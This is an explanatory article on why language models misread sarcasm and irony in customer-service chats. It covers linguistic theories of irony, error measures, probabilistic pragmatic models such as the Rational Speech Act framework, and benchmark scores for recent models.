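# How language models misread sarcasm and irony in customer conversations

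## What sarcasm is and what an assistant loses by missing it

Irony is saying one thing and meaning another, often the opposite. Sarcasm is irony used to criticise or mock a person or thing. Customers often complain sarcastically, which causes problems for the chat assistants that many companies now use to handle messages before support staff do. These assistants run on language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce writing. A model can interpret every word of a sarcastic complaint correctly and still respond to its literal meaning instead of what the customer meant.

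Suppose a customer asks a shop's chat assistant for a refund on a kettle that arrived broken. The assistant replies with a menu of options to track an order, change an address or find a store. The customer asks twice more and gets the same menu each time, then writes, "Great, that was really helpful."

Taken literally, that is a thank-you. An assistant that reads it this way will reply with something like "You're welcome! Is there anything else I can do for you today?" and may then close the chat. The customer meant something closer to "that was no help at all, and I have had enough." A sensible reply would apologise, drop the menu, and either start the refund or pass the conversation to a person.

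By replying cheerfully, the assistant leaves the refund undone and misses the most useful thing the customer has told it so far, which is that its answers are failing. If the company counts thankful messages as a sign of satisfaction, it will also record this complaint as praise. The assistant could not have detected the sarcasm from the five words alone, because a customer whose refund went through at the first request could send the same words and mean them.

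### Surface sentiment and intended meaning

Surface sentiment is the positive or negative feeling that the words alone express. Intended meaning is what the speaker wants the listener to understand. In the refund chat, the surface sentiment is positive but the intended meaning is a complaint.

Sometimes a sarcastic sentence differs from its plain meaning by a single word. For *Sarcasm SIGN*, Peled and Reichart (2017) collected 3,000 tweets that their writers had tagged #sarcasm, and had five freelance writers put each one into plain language. "How I love Mondays" needs only "hate" in place of "love". Other tweets can't be fixed by swapping a word, and a reader can't make sense of "Way to go California!" without knowing what California had just done. The freelancers left some tweets unchanged because they could not see the sarcasm, even though the writers had tagged it. Peled and Reichart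 also trained two translation programs on the rewrites. Given "You're the best", one program returned the sentence unchanged and the other produced "You're my best friend". Those programs are primitive by today's standards, but the example is still useful because a short compliment with no context gives a reader very few clues about whether it is sarcastic.

Sarcasm does not always mean the opposite of its words, either. Suppose the refund customer had written, "Could I see the menu one more time?" The question has no positive word to reverse, and the customer does not mean "I could not see the menu". The request is still sarcastic, and an assistant that takes it literally will show the menu a fourth time.

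*SarcasTraps* (2026), a study of sarcasm and hate speech in Turkish, notes that scholars disagree on whether sarcasm is a kind of irony or separate from it, and that Turkish has no exact equivalent of the word "sarcasm". Research papers often use "sarcasm" and "irony" interchangeably. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) defines sarcasm as saying the opposite of what one means, often for a humorous, ironic or critical effect, a definition that would include friendly jokes. A narrower definition, irony with a target, suits customer conversations better because the target is usually the company, which needs to know when customers are criticizing it.

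One reason customers use sarcasm is that it lets them complain while seeming less rude or unfair, according to research that *SarcasTraps* cites. However, McGraw (2020), in a report for the Marketing Science Institute, found that people in customer service roles typically give humorous complaints, a category broader than sarcasm, lower priority than serious ones. An assistant that misses the sarcasm entirely gives the complaint no priority.

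### Lies, plain complaints and ironic praise

A sarcastic speaker and a liar both say something false, but the liar wants the listener to believe it, while the sarcastic speaker wants the listener to see that it is false. *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Sun and Guan, 2026) uses test stories built around this contrast. In one, Amy and Cathy sing off key in an opera, and some of the audience chuckle. Afterwards Amy says, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." This is irony if she says it to Cathy, who was there, but a lie if she says it to a strict director who may dismiss singers for mistakes.

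People take years to learn to recognize irony. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, review studies in which young children take an ironic remark for a mistake and older children take it for a lie. In one of those studies, children could not reliably tell irony from deception until about 13.

Both of these other readings are possible in the refund chat. The customer may wrongly think that one of the menus has started the refund, in which case the thanks are sincere. Or the customer may have given up and is just being polite before leaving, which makes "Great, that was really helpful" a white lie. The distinction matters less to the shop than to a linguist, because in all three cases the customer still has no refund.

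A plain complaint such as "Your menu is useless" is much easier to interpret because both its words and its meaning are negative. The paper *My life is miserable, have to sign 500 autographs everyday* (2024), which is mainly about boasts phrased as complaints, similarly distinguishes complaints, which are negative on the surface and underneath, from sarcasm, which looks positive but is meant to hurt. A program that only adds up positive and negative words can therefore handle a plain complaint but will mistake the sarcastic version for praise.

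A customer might also write, "You're terrible, you fixed it in a minute." This is ironic praise, which *Studying Irony Detection Beyond Ironic Criticism* (Bruntsch and Ruch, 2017) defines as a mock negative evaluation of positive circumstances. The message is ironic but not sarcastic, since the customer is pleased. An assistant that reads it literally will mistake a compliment for a complaint.

Ironic praise seems to be harder to catch than ironic criticism. In *Children's Processing of Written Ironic Praise and Ironic Criticism*, Zhong and Liu (2026) gave short stories to 96 Shanghai schoolchildren aged 7 to 11, who understood ironic praise less accurately than ironic criticism and spent longer rereading the text. Another reading study, *Context and working memory capacity affect the processing of written irony*, found that Chinese readers needed more time for ironic praise, especially when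 the story gave them little help. Bruntsch and Ruch offer a plausible reason. People generally expect things to go well, so when things go badly, the listener sees at once what a sarcastic remark refers to. Ironic praise refers to an expectation that things would go badly, which the listener has to work out. For example, "You're terrible, you fixed it in a minute" makes most sense from someone who expected the call to take all afternoon.

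### Three accounts of irony

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Grice assumed that people in a conversation cooperate and follow certain rules, which he called maxims. The maxim of quality tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false. Breaking it quietly misleads the listener, but Grice calls it flouting when a speaker breaks the maxim so openly that the listener can hardly fail to notice. In his example, X has betrayed A's secret to a business rival, and A says "X is a fine friend" to people who know this. They can see that A does not believe it, and A knows they can. Unless the remark is pointless, A must be trying to convey some related claim, and the most obvious one is the contradictory, that X is not a fine friend. In the refund chat, both sides can likewise see three requests and three identical menus, so "helpful" is openly false. On Grice's account, a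 reader should look for a clash between the sentence and facts that both sides know.

That explains how a listener gets to the opposite meaning, but it does less to explain why a speaker would bother to say the opposite of what they mean. The linguists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson pressed this point, and Mazzarella and Pouscoulous illustrate it with an example. Diana recommends a restaurant, Nausicaa and Richard have a dreadful lunch there, and Nausicaa says, "The food is really succulent!" If Richard already knows what she thinks of the food, he learns nothing new from the opposite of her sentence. If he doesn't know, sarcasm is an oddly roundabout way to tell him.

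Sperber and Wilson answer that she is echoing a thought, in this case Diana's, to reject it. She is communicating her attitude to the thought, which is that it was silly to believe it. An echo can also work without any false statement. Nausicaa might ask Richard whether he remembered to take the restaurant's business card, which mocks their earlier hope that they would want to come back. The cue is that the sentence repeats or alludes to something earlier in the conversation or a shared expectation. If the shop's assistant had opened with "I'm here to help!", the customer's "really helpful" would be a mocking echo of that line.

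A 1984 study that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous describe supports the idea. In it, a character who has found her way says, "We are definitely lost!" Readers were more likely to take this as irony if someone earlier in the story had said, "We are getting lost!" The cue is harder to use when no one has said anything similar. Customers always expect a help service to help, so there is always an expectation they could be echoing, and its presence is weak evidence of sarcasm.

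Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig proposed a different account in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984). They argued that an ironic speaker plays someone with poor judgment talking to an uninformed audience, and expects the real listener to see through the act. The refund customer would be playing someone who asks for a refund, gets a list of store locations, and is delighted. So a reader should ask who could say this sincerely, and whether the listener knows enough to see that the speaker is not that person.

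Knowing something about the speaker helps people recognize sarcasm. In one experiment that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review, participants found the same statements more sarcastic from speakers with jobs such as comedian than from speakers with jobs such as English professor. A support assistant seldom has such useful information about a customer, and may have only a name and an order number.

Wilson (2006), in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, acknowledges that some scholars have found echo and pretence impossible to tell apart, and the choice between them probably matters little for sorting customer messages. Grice's cue, a clash with the facts, is the easiest to check, but it isn't enough on its own because lies clash with the facts too. Telling sarcasm from a lie takes some idea of what the speaker thinks the listener knows. That information comes mostly from the rest of the conversation,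 or from what the two sides know about each other, and very little of it is in the sentence itself.

### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

A model misses sarcasm when it takes a sarcastic message as sincere, as in the refund chat. The 2025 paper *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* gives an example from a system in which several language models each judge one aspect of a message. The message was "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." One model scored the literal wording as strongly positive, at 0.80. Another scored what social norms would lead one to expect, also at 0.80. The system looks for a gap between these two scores. It found none, so it classed the message as sincere.

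A false alarm is a sincere message that the model takes as sarcastic. For example, a customer gets a refund at the first request, writes "Great, that was really helpful", and receives an apology and an offer to speak to a manager. Current models make this error too. When Guo and colleagues compared ten models with 300 people, the models were much more likely to call an ambiguous remark ironic. People also misread irony. Bruntsch and Ruch cite an irony test on which college students' error rates ranged from 5.6 to 24.1 percent, depending on the difficulty of the item.

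Researchers count both errors with a few standard measures. In this invented example, a detector sorts 100 customer messages, 10 of them sarcastic.

| | Detector flags as sarcastic | Detector passes as sincere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic messages | 8 | 2 (missed sarcasm) | 10 |
| Sincere messages | 8 (false alarms) | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are sarcastic, here 8 of 16, or 0.50. Recall is the share of sarcastic messages that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.62 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector that flagged all 100 messages would not get a high F1. Its recall would be 1.00 and its precision 0.10, which gives an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18.

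Accuracy, the share of all messages that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure when sarcasm is rare. The detector in the table classifies 90 of 100 messages correctly, but a program that labeled every message sincere would have the same accuracy and catch no sarcasm.

The base rate is the share of messages that are sarcastic, in this case 10 percent, and precision depends heavily on it. Suppose the same detector, which catches 80 percent of sarcastic messages and wrongly flags about 9 percent of sincere ones, gets 100 messages. If 50 of them are sarcastic, its precision rises to 0.90. If only 2 are sarcastic, precision falls to about 0.16, and roughly five of every six flags are wrong.

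The effect is also large with real figures. In a 2023 test published in *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT 100 news headlines, 50 from the satirical site The Onion and 50 from HuffPost. It caught 28 of the satirical headlines and raised 7 false alarms, for a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.56. It missed "NASA Now Almost Positive Mars Is Rocky", for example. At the same error rates on the 100 customer messages in the table, it would have caught 5 or 6 of the 10 sarcastic ones and raised 12 or 13 false alarms, for a precision of about 0.31. Newer models do better, but their precision also falls when sarcasm is rarer.

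F1 also weights precision and recall equally, but a shop may not. In the chat itself, missing the sarcasm leaves a customer with a broken kettle and no refund, whereas a false alarm produces an unnecessary apology. For a manager who counts sarcastic complaints each month, false alarms do more damage, and the detector in the table would report 16 such complaints when there were 10.

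## How a listener gets from the words to the intended meaning

The base rate matters for reading one message as well as for counting a hundred. Before reading the refund customer's message, "Great, that was really helpful", a reader already has some idea of how likely it is that the assistant's answers were useless. The message raises or lowers that estimate, and probability theory gives a rule for how much.

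Suppose the customer found the answers either useless or helpful. The numbers in this example are invented. Customers who got useless answers seldom write praise, since most complain plainly or leave, so perhaps 5 in 100 would send this sentence. Customers who got real help send it more often, say 40 in 100. The reader also needs a prior, which is the probability that the answers were useless, estimated before reading the message. Someone who has watched the assistant show the same menu three times might set it at 0.9.

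The customer could have written this praise after useless answers, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, or after helpful ones, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The first case makes up 53 percent of the total, so the praise is slightly more likely to be sarcastic than sincere. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, and the result depends heavily on the prior, which here is the 0.9 probability that the answers were useless.

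| Prior that the answers were useless | Useless, and wrote the praise | Helpful, and wrote the praise | Probability of sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.320 | 3% |

The customer's words and habits are the same in every row, and only the reader's knowledge of the situation changes. A model that is given only the last message, or a log that doesn't show that the refund failed, is in one of the lower rows. It would be right to take the sentence as thanks from that information, and a more capable model would do the same.

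A happy customer is eight times as likely to write the sentence as an unhappy one, so sarcasm is the better guess only when the prior probability that the customer is unhappy is above 8/9. Three identical menus are strong evidence of unhappiness, so a prior that high is plausible. At a prior of 0.99, the probability of sarcasm is 93 percent. The customer's habits also matter. If this customer has already been sarcastic twice, the chance of praise after a useless answer might be 20 in 100 instead of 5, which at a prior of 0.5 raises the probability of sarcasm from 11 to 33 percent. Splitting customers into happy and unhappy is crude because it counts a customer who has given up and is only being polite as sarcastic.

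People also depend on the situation. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, gave people and models short stories that end in a remark, such as a father saying "Oh, it is so pleasant here" while his children fight in the back of the car. When they removed the stories and left only the remarks, accuracy fell more for irony than for white lies, metaphors or indirect requests, for both the 30 people and the three models.

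When the text describes the situation, it affects how a model processes the words. *Emo-H2A* (2026), which uses a language model's internal state to control a robot's face, placed the same positive quotation after a bad situation and after a good one. In a very small model, the positive feeling that could be read from the key word was 0.22 lower on average after the bad situation. The shift is in the right direction, but it doesn't establish that the model would have answered the speaker correctly.

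### The Rational Speech Act model

The calculation above assumed that 5 in 100 customers who get useless answers write praise. A theory of irony should explain why any of them would. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Act model in 2012. It is meant to derive such numbers from the assumption that speakers choose their words sensibly and listeners know it. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, they present it as a general account of how people work out what an utterance means from what they know of the speaker, the language and the context.

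The model has three layers. In the formulas, u is the utterance, m is a possible meaning, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the results need scaling to add up to 1.

The literal listener keeps only the meanings that make the sentence true, and weights them by the prior:

L₀(m | u) ∝ [1 if u is literally true of m, otherwise 0] × P(m)

The speaker has a meaning in mind and prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to it:

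S₁(u | m) ∝ L₀(m | u)^α × P(u)

Here P(u) is how readily people use the sentence in general, and α is how strongly the speaker cares about being informative. The pragmatic listener then works backwards from the sentence to the meaning that a speaker of this kind probably had:

L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

The last formula is Bayes' rule again, with the speaker model supplying the numbers that the refund example made up.

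The rational speech act model works well for messages that mean more than they literally say. Suppose a customer writes "Some of my parcels arrived." The sentence is literally true even if all of them arrived, so a literal listener with equal priors gives "all" and "some but not all" a probability of 50 percent each. But a customer whose parcels had all arrived could have written "All of my parcels arrived", which the literal listener can take only one way. With the rationality parameter α at 1 and both sentences equally common, that customer writes "some" only a third of the time, while a customer with a missing parcel always writes "some". The pragmatic listener therefore assigns a 75 percent probability to a missing parcel.

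The model fails on sarcasm at its first layer, the literal listener. "Really helpful" isn't literally true of a useless answer, so the literal listener gives "useless" a probability of zero. The speaker therefore never uses the sentence for that meaning, and the pragmatic listener multiplies the prior by zero. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds for every meaning the words exclude, whatever the prior, as long as α is above zero. In its example, someone says "The weather is amazing" during a blizzard, and the listener in the basic model concludes that the speaker finds the blizzard amazing.

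The textbook chapter *Inferring the Question-Under-Discussion* says the basic model has trouble with irony because it can only narrow a literal meaning. It can get from "some" to "some but not all" because "some but not all" is one of the cases "some" covers, but it can't get from "helpful" to "useless" because "helpful" doesn't cover "useless". The speaker in this model never breaks Grice's maxim of quality, which forbids saying what you believe to be false, so the listener has no open violation to reason from.

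### Adding the speaker's feelings

Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, dropped the assumption that the speaker is always trying to describe the facts. Their speaker may want to convey a feeling instead. They split feeling into valence, which is whether it is positive or negative, and arousal, which is how strong it is. The listener doesn't know whether the speaker's aim is to convey the facts, the valence or the arousal, and so adds up over all three:

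L₁(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) × P(A | s) × Σ_q P(q) × S₁(u | s, A, q)

Here s is the state of the world, A is the speaker's feeling about it, and q is the speaker's aim. The speaker cares only whether the literal listener correctly infers the information relevant to that aim.

The refund chat shows why this helps. Suppose that the customer can write only "really helpful" or "useless", that useless answers leave 99 percent of customers with a negative feeling and helpful ones leave 99 percent with a positive feeling, and that both kinds of answer stir up equally strong feelings. After a useless answer:

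- a customer who wants to report the facts never writes "really helpful";
- a customer who wants to show whether the feeling is good or bad writes it about 2 times in 100;
- a customer who only wants to show how strong the feeling is can use either phrase, because both go with strong feelings, and so writes "really helpful" half the time.

If the three aims are equally common, the chance of praise after a useless answer is (0 + 0.02 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.17. After a helpful answer it is about 0.83. If the listener starts out 90 percent sure that the answer was useless, the probability of the sarcastic reading is 65 percent. Without the third aim, it is 8 percent.

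The same pattern holds in Kao and Goodman's full model, which has five weather states. Linglib (2026) is a library of linguistic theories written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Its entry *Let's Talk (Ironically) About the Weather* contains a proof that a listener who hears "terrible" on a pleasant day infers a positive feeling, and that this inference fails without the arousal aim.

Kao and Goodman chose the weather because a speaker and a listener at the same window can both see it. In their first experiment, 49 people rated nine pictures of sunny, cloudy and stormy views to supply the priors. In the second, 59 people read what someone at the window said and judged what she really thought. They rated "The weather is terrible" 0.90 for irony with one of the sunny pictures and 0.15 with one of the stormy ones. The table gives the correlation between several models' predictions and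 people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | What the weather is like | Whether the speaker feels good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Ignores the words and uses only the prior | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Adds valence | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Adds valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Estimated ceiling, given noise in people's answers | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A model that doesn't use the remark at all predicts listeners' judgments of the weather almost as well as the full model does. Modeling the speaker helps more with predicting what listeners think the speaker feels, but only if the model includes arousal. Kao and Goodman also tuned three settings to fit the same answers they tested the model on, which makes the full model look slightly better than it is.

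Expressing arousal is a believable motive for someone shouting about a storm, but it fits dry, weary sarcasm less well. A tired customer on the fourth menu may not be expressing strong feeling. Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model also leaves out the intuitions behind the echo and pretence accounts.

### Adding a hidden strategy

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues argue that a speaker's motives are too hard to list. A teacher who says "This one is really sharp" about a pupil who failed an exam may be frustrated, joking, trying to get the principal's attention, or just using a stock phrase. Their listener therefore leaves the motive out and asks which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using, such as literal speech, irony or exaggeration. A function f_r replaces the literal listener's true-or-false check. For irony, it is 1 for the opposite of what the words say and 0 for the literal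 meaning. With c for the context and r for the strategy, the literal listener becomes:

L₀(m | c, u, r) ∝ f_r(c, m, u) × P(m | c)

The speaker and the pragmatic listener work as before, separately for each strategy. Because the listener can't see the strategy, the last step adds up over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is:

L₁(m | c, u) = Σ_r L₁(m | c, u, r) × P(r | c, u)

In the refund chat, the literal strategy leads to "helpful" and the ironic one leads to "useless". If the reader thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the customer is being ironic, "useless" gets a probability of 0.7. This removes the zero, but the reader still has to estimate P(r | c, u), which includes how likely it is that the customer is being ironic.

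One solution is to infer the strategy and the meaning together. Linglib's *(RSA)²* does this for the weather example, starting with equal odds on irony and literal speech, and includes a proof that the ironic reading is more probable exactly when the prior favours the opposite of what the words say. Equal odds overestimate irony, since few customers are sarcastic half the time. If one customer in nine is sarcastic, a prior of 0.9 for the opposite meaning again gives a 53 percent probability of irony, because the odds of sarcasm are 1 to 8, the same ratio as 0.05 to 0.4 in the first calculation.

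On Kao and Goodman's weather data, the strategy model's probabilities differed from people's by 0.123 on average, compared with 0.128 for the model that includes feelings. On a set of exaggerated prices, the strategy model did slightly worse, at 0.047 compared with 0.044. The weather result is less impressive than it looks because human readers had already done the hardest step. The researchers took P(r | c, u) from people's ratings of how ironic each remark was, and trained a small neural network on people's answers to supply f_r.

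### The strategy model with a language model inside

A customer service system has no human ratings to use, so the more relevant test is one where a language model produces all the numbers. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues extended PragMega, the set of multiple-choice stories that Hu and colleagues used. Their final test had 25 pairs of stories. Both stories in a pair end in the same remark, which is ironic in one and sincere in the other. In one pair, Bruce comes home and tells his children "I love how clean your room is", and they either have or haven't tidied up. Each story offers four meanings: the literal one, the ironic one, and two wrong answers.

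The reader was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model even by the standards of 2025. The researchers asked it four separate questions about each story and took the probability it gave to each option, averaged over different orders of the options:

1. What does the speaker mean?
2. Is the speaker sincere or not?
3. What does the speaker mean, assuming that he or she is sincere, or is not?
4. What is the speaker likely to mean, going by the story alone, without the remark?

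The answer to the first question is the plain model's reading. The second question supplies the strategy, the third stands in for the literal listener, and the fourth supplies the prior. A second model, Llama-8B, wrote 50 alternatives for the speaker layer to compare with what the speaker said.

On the ironic stories, the plain model gave the right meaning a probability of only 0.48, while every version of the strategy model gave it more than 0.8. On the sincere stories, the plain model gave the right meaning 0.95, and the best strategy version gave it 0.77. Over all 50 stories, that version averaged 0.85 and the plain model 0.73, but half of those stories were ironic. If 10 of every 100 positive messages were sarcastic, the plain model would average 0.90, and the strategy version would average 0.79 even with a perfect score on the sarcastic ones.

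The second question caused the drop. On ironic stories, the model gave "not sincere" a probability of 0.88, but on sincere stories it gave "sincere" only 0.55, not much better than chance. When the researchers told it the correct strategy to assume, it gave the correct meaning 0.92 on ironic stories and 0.95 on sincere ones. So even this small model could work out what a sarcastic remark meant once it was told the remark was sarcastic, but it had trouble telling sarcastic remarks from sincere ones. The best version of the strategy model committed to whichever strategy looked likelier and dropped the other, which kept some of that uncertainty out of the final answer.

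The researchers also had a program try to discover the strategies itself by grouping similar remarks. This version gave the right meaning a probability of 0.91 on ironic stories but 0.28 on sincere ones, close to the 0.25 expected from picking at random among four options.

### How much of the work the prior does

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. When they gave every meaning the same prior probability, the pragmatic listener's probability for the right meaning fell from 0.84 to 0.51 in the best case. In the version without strategies, it fell from 0.76 to 0.44, well below the 0.73 that the plain model reached without reasoning about the speaker. They concluded that most of the pragmatic listener's gain came from the prior, not from reasoning about the speaker. Giving every sentence the same P(u) did not hurt performance.

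They attribute this to the alternative remarks, because Llama tended to write plain paraphrases of what the speaker meant, such as "Her scores were well below average" for the failed pupil. A speaker who thinks the pupil isn't clever then has dozens of good ways to say so, and the ironic one gets only a small share of the probability, so hearing it counts as evidence against the correct meaning. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, give some reason to think this is fixable. In their tests on other kinds of indirect meaning, language models were good at proposing alternatives, but less good at scoring them on theoretical measures than at giving intuitive judgments.

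The prior in this experiment came from a prompt that told the whole story and ended with something like "John said something." The model could often guess the answer from that, because a teacher discussing a failed exam probably won't call the pupil smart. A person reading a support log can take the same shortcut, with the same risk. If they relied on the log alone, they would read every thank-you after a rough conversation as sarcasm.

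A model can also have a good prior and fail to use it. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) studied exaggeration, a close relative of irony, using remarks such as "It cost $10,000" about an electric kettle. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, what kettles, watches and laptops usually cost, and the answers correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. But when asked what a speaker had really paid, the models leaned towards the stated price, and the correlation was only 0.37 to 0.53. It rose above 0.9 when the researchers instead calculated the interpretations by putting each model's own priors into the Rational Speech Act formulas, with two settings tuned to the human data.

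They also put worked examples of the reasoning in the prompt. An example that covered both the speaker's aims and normal prices raised the correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. One that covered only normal prices did better, at 0.60 to 0.77, and one that covered only the speaker's aims reached 0.47 to 0.55. The useful part was the reminder to check the words against what is likely to be true.

Making that check for a kettle's price takes only general knowledge, which a language model picks up in training. But the model can learn whether this customer's refund went through only from the conversation or the shop's records.

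## How irony understanding is tested and what models score

Researchers test irony understanding in two main ways, which differ in how much context they give the model. In a labeling test, the model usually reads only a short text, such as a tweet, a Reddit comment or a line from a sitcom, and answers "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic". In a story test, it reads a few sentences about what has just happened, then chooses or explains what a speaker meant. For the refund chat, a labeling test would contain only "Great, that was really helpful", while a story test would also describe the broken kettle and the three identical menus.

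### Labeling texts

TweetEval, a public collection of labeled tweets, includes one saying that people who tell anxious people to stop worrying "are my favorite kind of people". The correct label is "irony". The tweet also carries the tag #not, which is a large hint.

The correct answers in such tests come from several sources. *SarcasmBench*, a comparison by Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024), uses six datasets. In one, the labels come from hashtags such as #sarcasm that people added to their own tweets, and the researchers discarded 7,804 of those tweets as unreliable. In two others, human annotators checked tweets that had been collected by hashtag. In a fourth, iSarcasmEval, the writers labeled their own texts. The last two contain posts from online debates.

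The researchers gave each text to eleven language models and told them to decide whether it was sarcastic and return only the label. The models got no examples and no further training, which is called zero-shot use. For comparison, the researchers trained eight smaller neural networks on labeled examples from each dataset. The smaller networks did better on average. Over the two debate datasets and iSarcasmEval, one of them, RoBERTa, had an average F1 of 71.3, and the best language model, GPT-4 Turbo, had 65.0. But GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than RoBERTa on three of the six datasets, including one of the debate sets, where it scored 78.7 and RoBERTa scored 69.9. Its worst result was on iSarcasmEval, where it scored 39.8 and RoBERTa scored 63.5.

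The gap on iSarcasmEval is probably smaller than it looks. Only about 13 percent of the test texts in that dataset are sarcastic. When the researchers put two labeled examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 rose to 52.3, still well behind RoBERTa. Yet the two had almost the same accuracy, at 79.3 and 78.9 percent. With so few sarcastic texts, a model with 78.9 percent accuracy can't have an F1 above about 55 on the sarcastic ones, even if it catches them all. RoBERTa's 63.5 must therefore be some other measure, probably an average of its F1 on sarcastic texts and its F1 on sincere ones. By that measure, GPT-4 Turbo would score about 70. (Neither model comes out well on accuracy, since a program that called every text sincere would get 87 percent.)

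So the trained networks won in 2024 on the published averages, but those averages probably overstate their lead.

### What 2026 models score

The most direct figures for recent models come from *Sentiment Analysis Benchmark Testing* (Arslan, 2026), published on AIMultiple, an industry analyst's website. Arslan gave ten models the first 200 tweets from each of five TweetEval tasks, with a plain instruction and no examples. One task was to spot irony, and another was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral.

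| Model | Irony (F1) | Positive, negative or neutral (average recall) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 91 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 91 | 75 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 mini | 91 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1-pro | 87 | 75 |
| GLM 5.1 | 87 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86 | 74 |
| Kimi k2.6 | 85 | 74 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82 | 74 |

With 200 tweets, chance alone can move a score of 90 by about four points either way, so the order of the models means little, but their overall level is more informative. On the same irony task, *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports an F1 of 69 for XLM-RoBERTa, a small network trained on labeled examples, and 66 for a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies. Language models with no special training now seem to do much better on these tweets than the kind of small network that beat them on average in 2024, although Arslan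 used only part of the test set and the models may have seen the public labels during training.

Arslan concludes that any of the ten models is a safe starting point for catching irony or sarcasm. Academic tests on other material give less reason for confidence. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (October 2026), Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues reported results for newer OpenAI models on a related task, deciding whether a sentence came from a satirical or a factual Romanian news article. They measured macro F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. On 391 sentences checked by human annotators, GPT-5 scored 61.1, GPT-6.1 Sol 59.1, GPT-6 Astra 58.3 and GPT-6 Sol 55.0. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 61.8, and 72.6 after training on labeled examples.

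The test was hard and partly artificial. The researchers replaced some Romanian words with English, German, French or Italian ones and removed the names of people and places. A single sentence from a satirical article may also contain nothing odd. On ordinary Romanian sentences, GPT-5 mini scored 71.3. Still, the newer models were no better than GPT-5, and training on examples helped more than using a bigger or newer model.

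Training also helped with lines from sitcoms. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tested four open models that process sound and images as well as text. Without training for the task, they had a macro F1 between 50 and 63. A support vector machine, an older and much simpler classifier, reached 70 after training on labeled lines. Training one of the four models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, raised its score from 55 to 72. These models are fairly small, and a company using a leading commercial model might get better results.

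### Why it helps to be asked

The models in Arslan's test did better at spotting irony than at labeling tweets as positive, negative or neutral, even though sentiment is supposed to be the easier task. One reason is that a question about irony prompts the model to look for a meaning other than the literal one.

A prompt for sentiment mentions only feelings. To label a sarcastic "Great, that was really helpful" correctly, the model has to consider sarcasm without being prompted, decide that it is likely, and infer that the underlying feeling is negative. If it skips the first step, it will answer "positive". A chat assistant has an even harder task because it has to reply to the message without being asked any question about it.

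The experiment by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, described earlier, supports this explanation. Their small model read ironic remarks much better once they told it to assume that the speaker was not sincere. A question about irony gives the same kind of help, but less of it, because it leaves both answers open.

Arslan's scores are weaker evidence for it. The two tasks use different tweets and different measures, and the sentiment task has three possible answers while the irony task has two. Most of the mistakes on sentiment may have nothing to do with irony, because the line between a neutral tweet and a mildly positive one is often unclear. The dataset labels a tweet about a virtual reality program that begins "Can't wait to try this" as "positive", and the writer probably meant it. A better test would ask the models both questions about the same sarcastic messages, then compare how often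 they spot the sarcasm with how often they get the feeling right.

A high score for detecting irony therefore does not show how well a company's satisfaction reports handle sarcasm, unless the software that produces the reports also checks for it.

### Choosing what the speaker meant

The best-known story test is PragMega, which Hu and colleagues used in the study that also showed how much irony depends on context. For the father who remarks how pleasant it is while his children fight in the car, the model chooses between four explanations, which in short are:

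1. The fighting is a pleasure to hear.
2. His wife's birthday has come to mind.
3. He has had enough of the arguing.
4. The air conditioning is keeping them cool.

The third is correct. Choosing the first is a literal error, meaning the model took the remark at face value. The fourth uses another sense of "pleasant", and the second has nothing to do with the story. The different kinds of wrong answer show how a model fails as well as how often. The researchers counted the answer number with the highest probability as each model's choice. They repeated every question with the options in five different orders, in case a model tended to pick a certain number regardless of content.

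One study compared seven models from 2022 or earlier with 374 people on PragMega, a test that covers seven kinds of indirect or figurative language with 20 to 40 items for each. The three smallest models did no better than guessing. The largest came close to people on some tasks, but irony was among the three weakest, along with jokes and remarks that openly break a rule of conversation. When the better models were wrong, they mostly chose the literal meaning, as people did, though people made this mistake less often.

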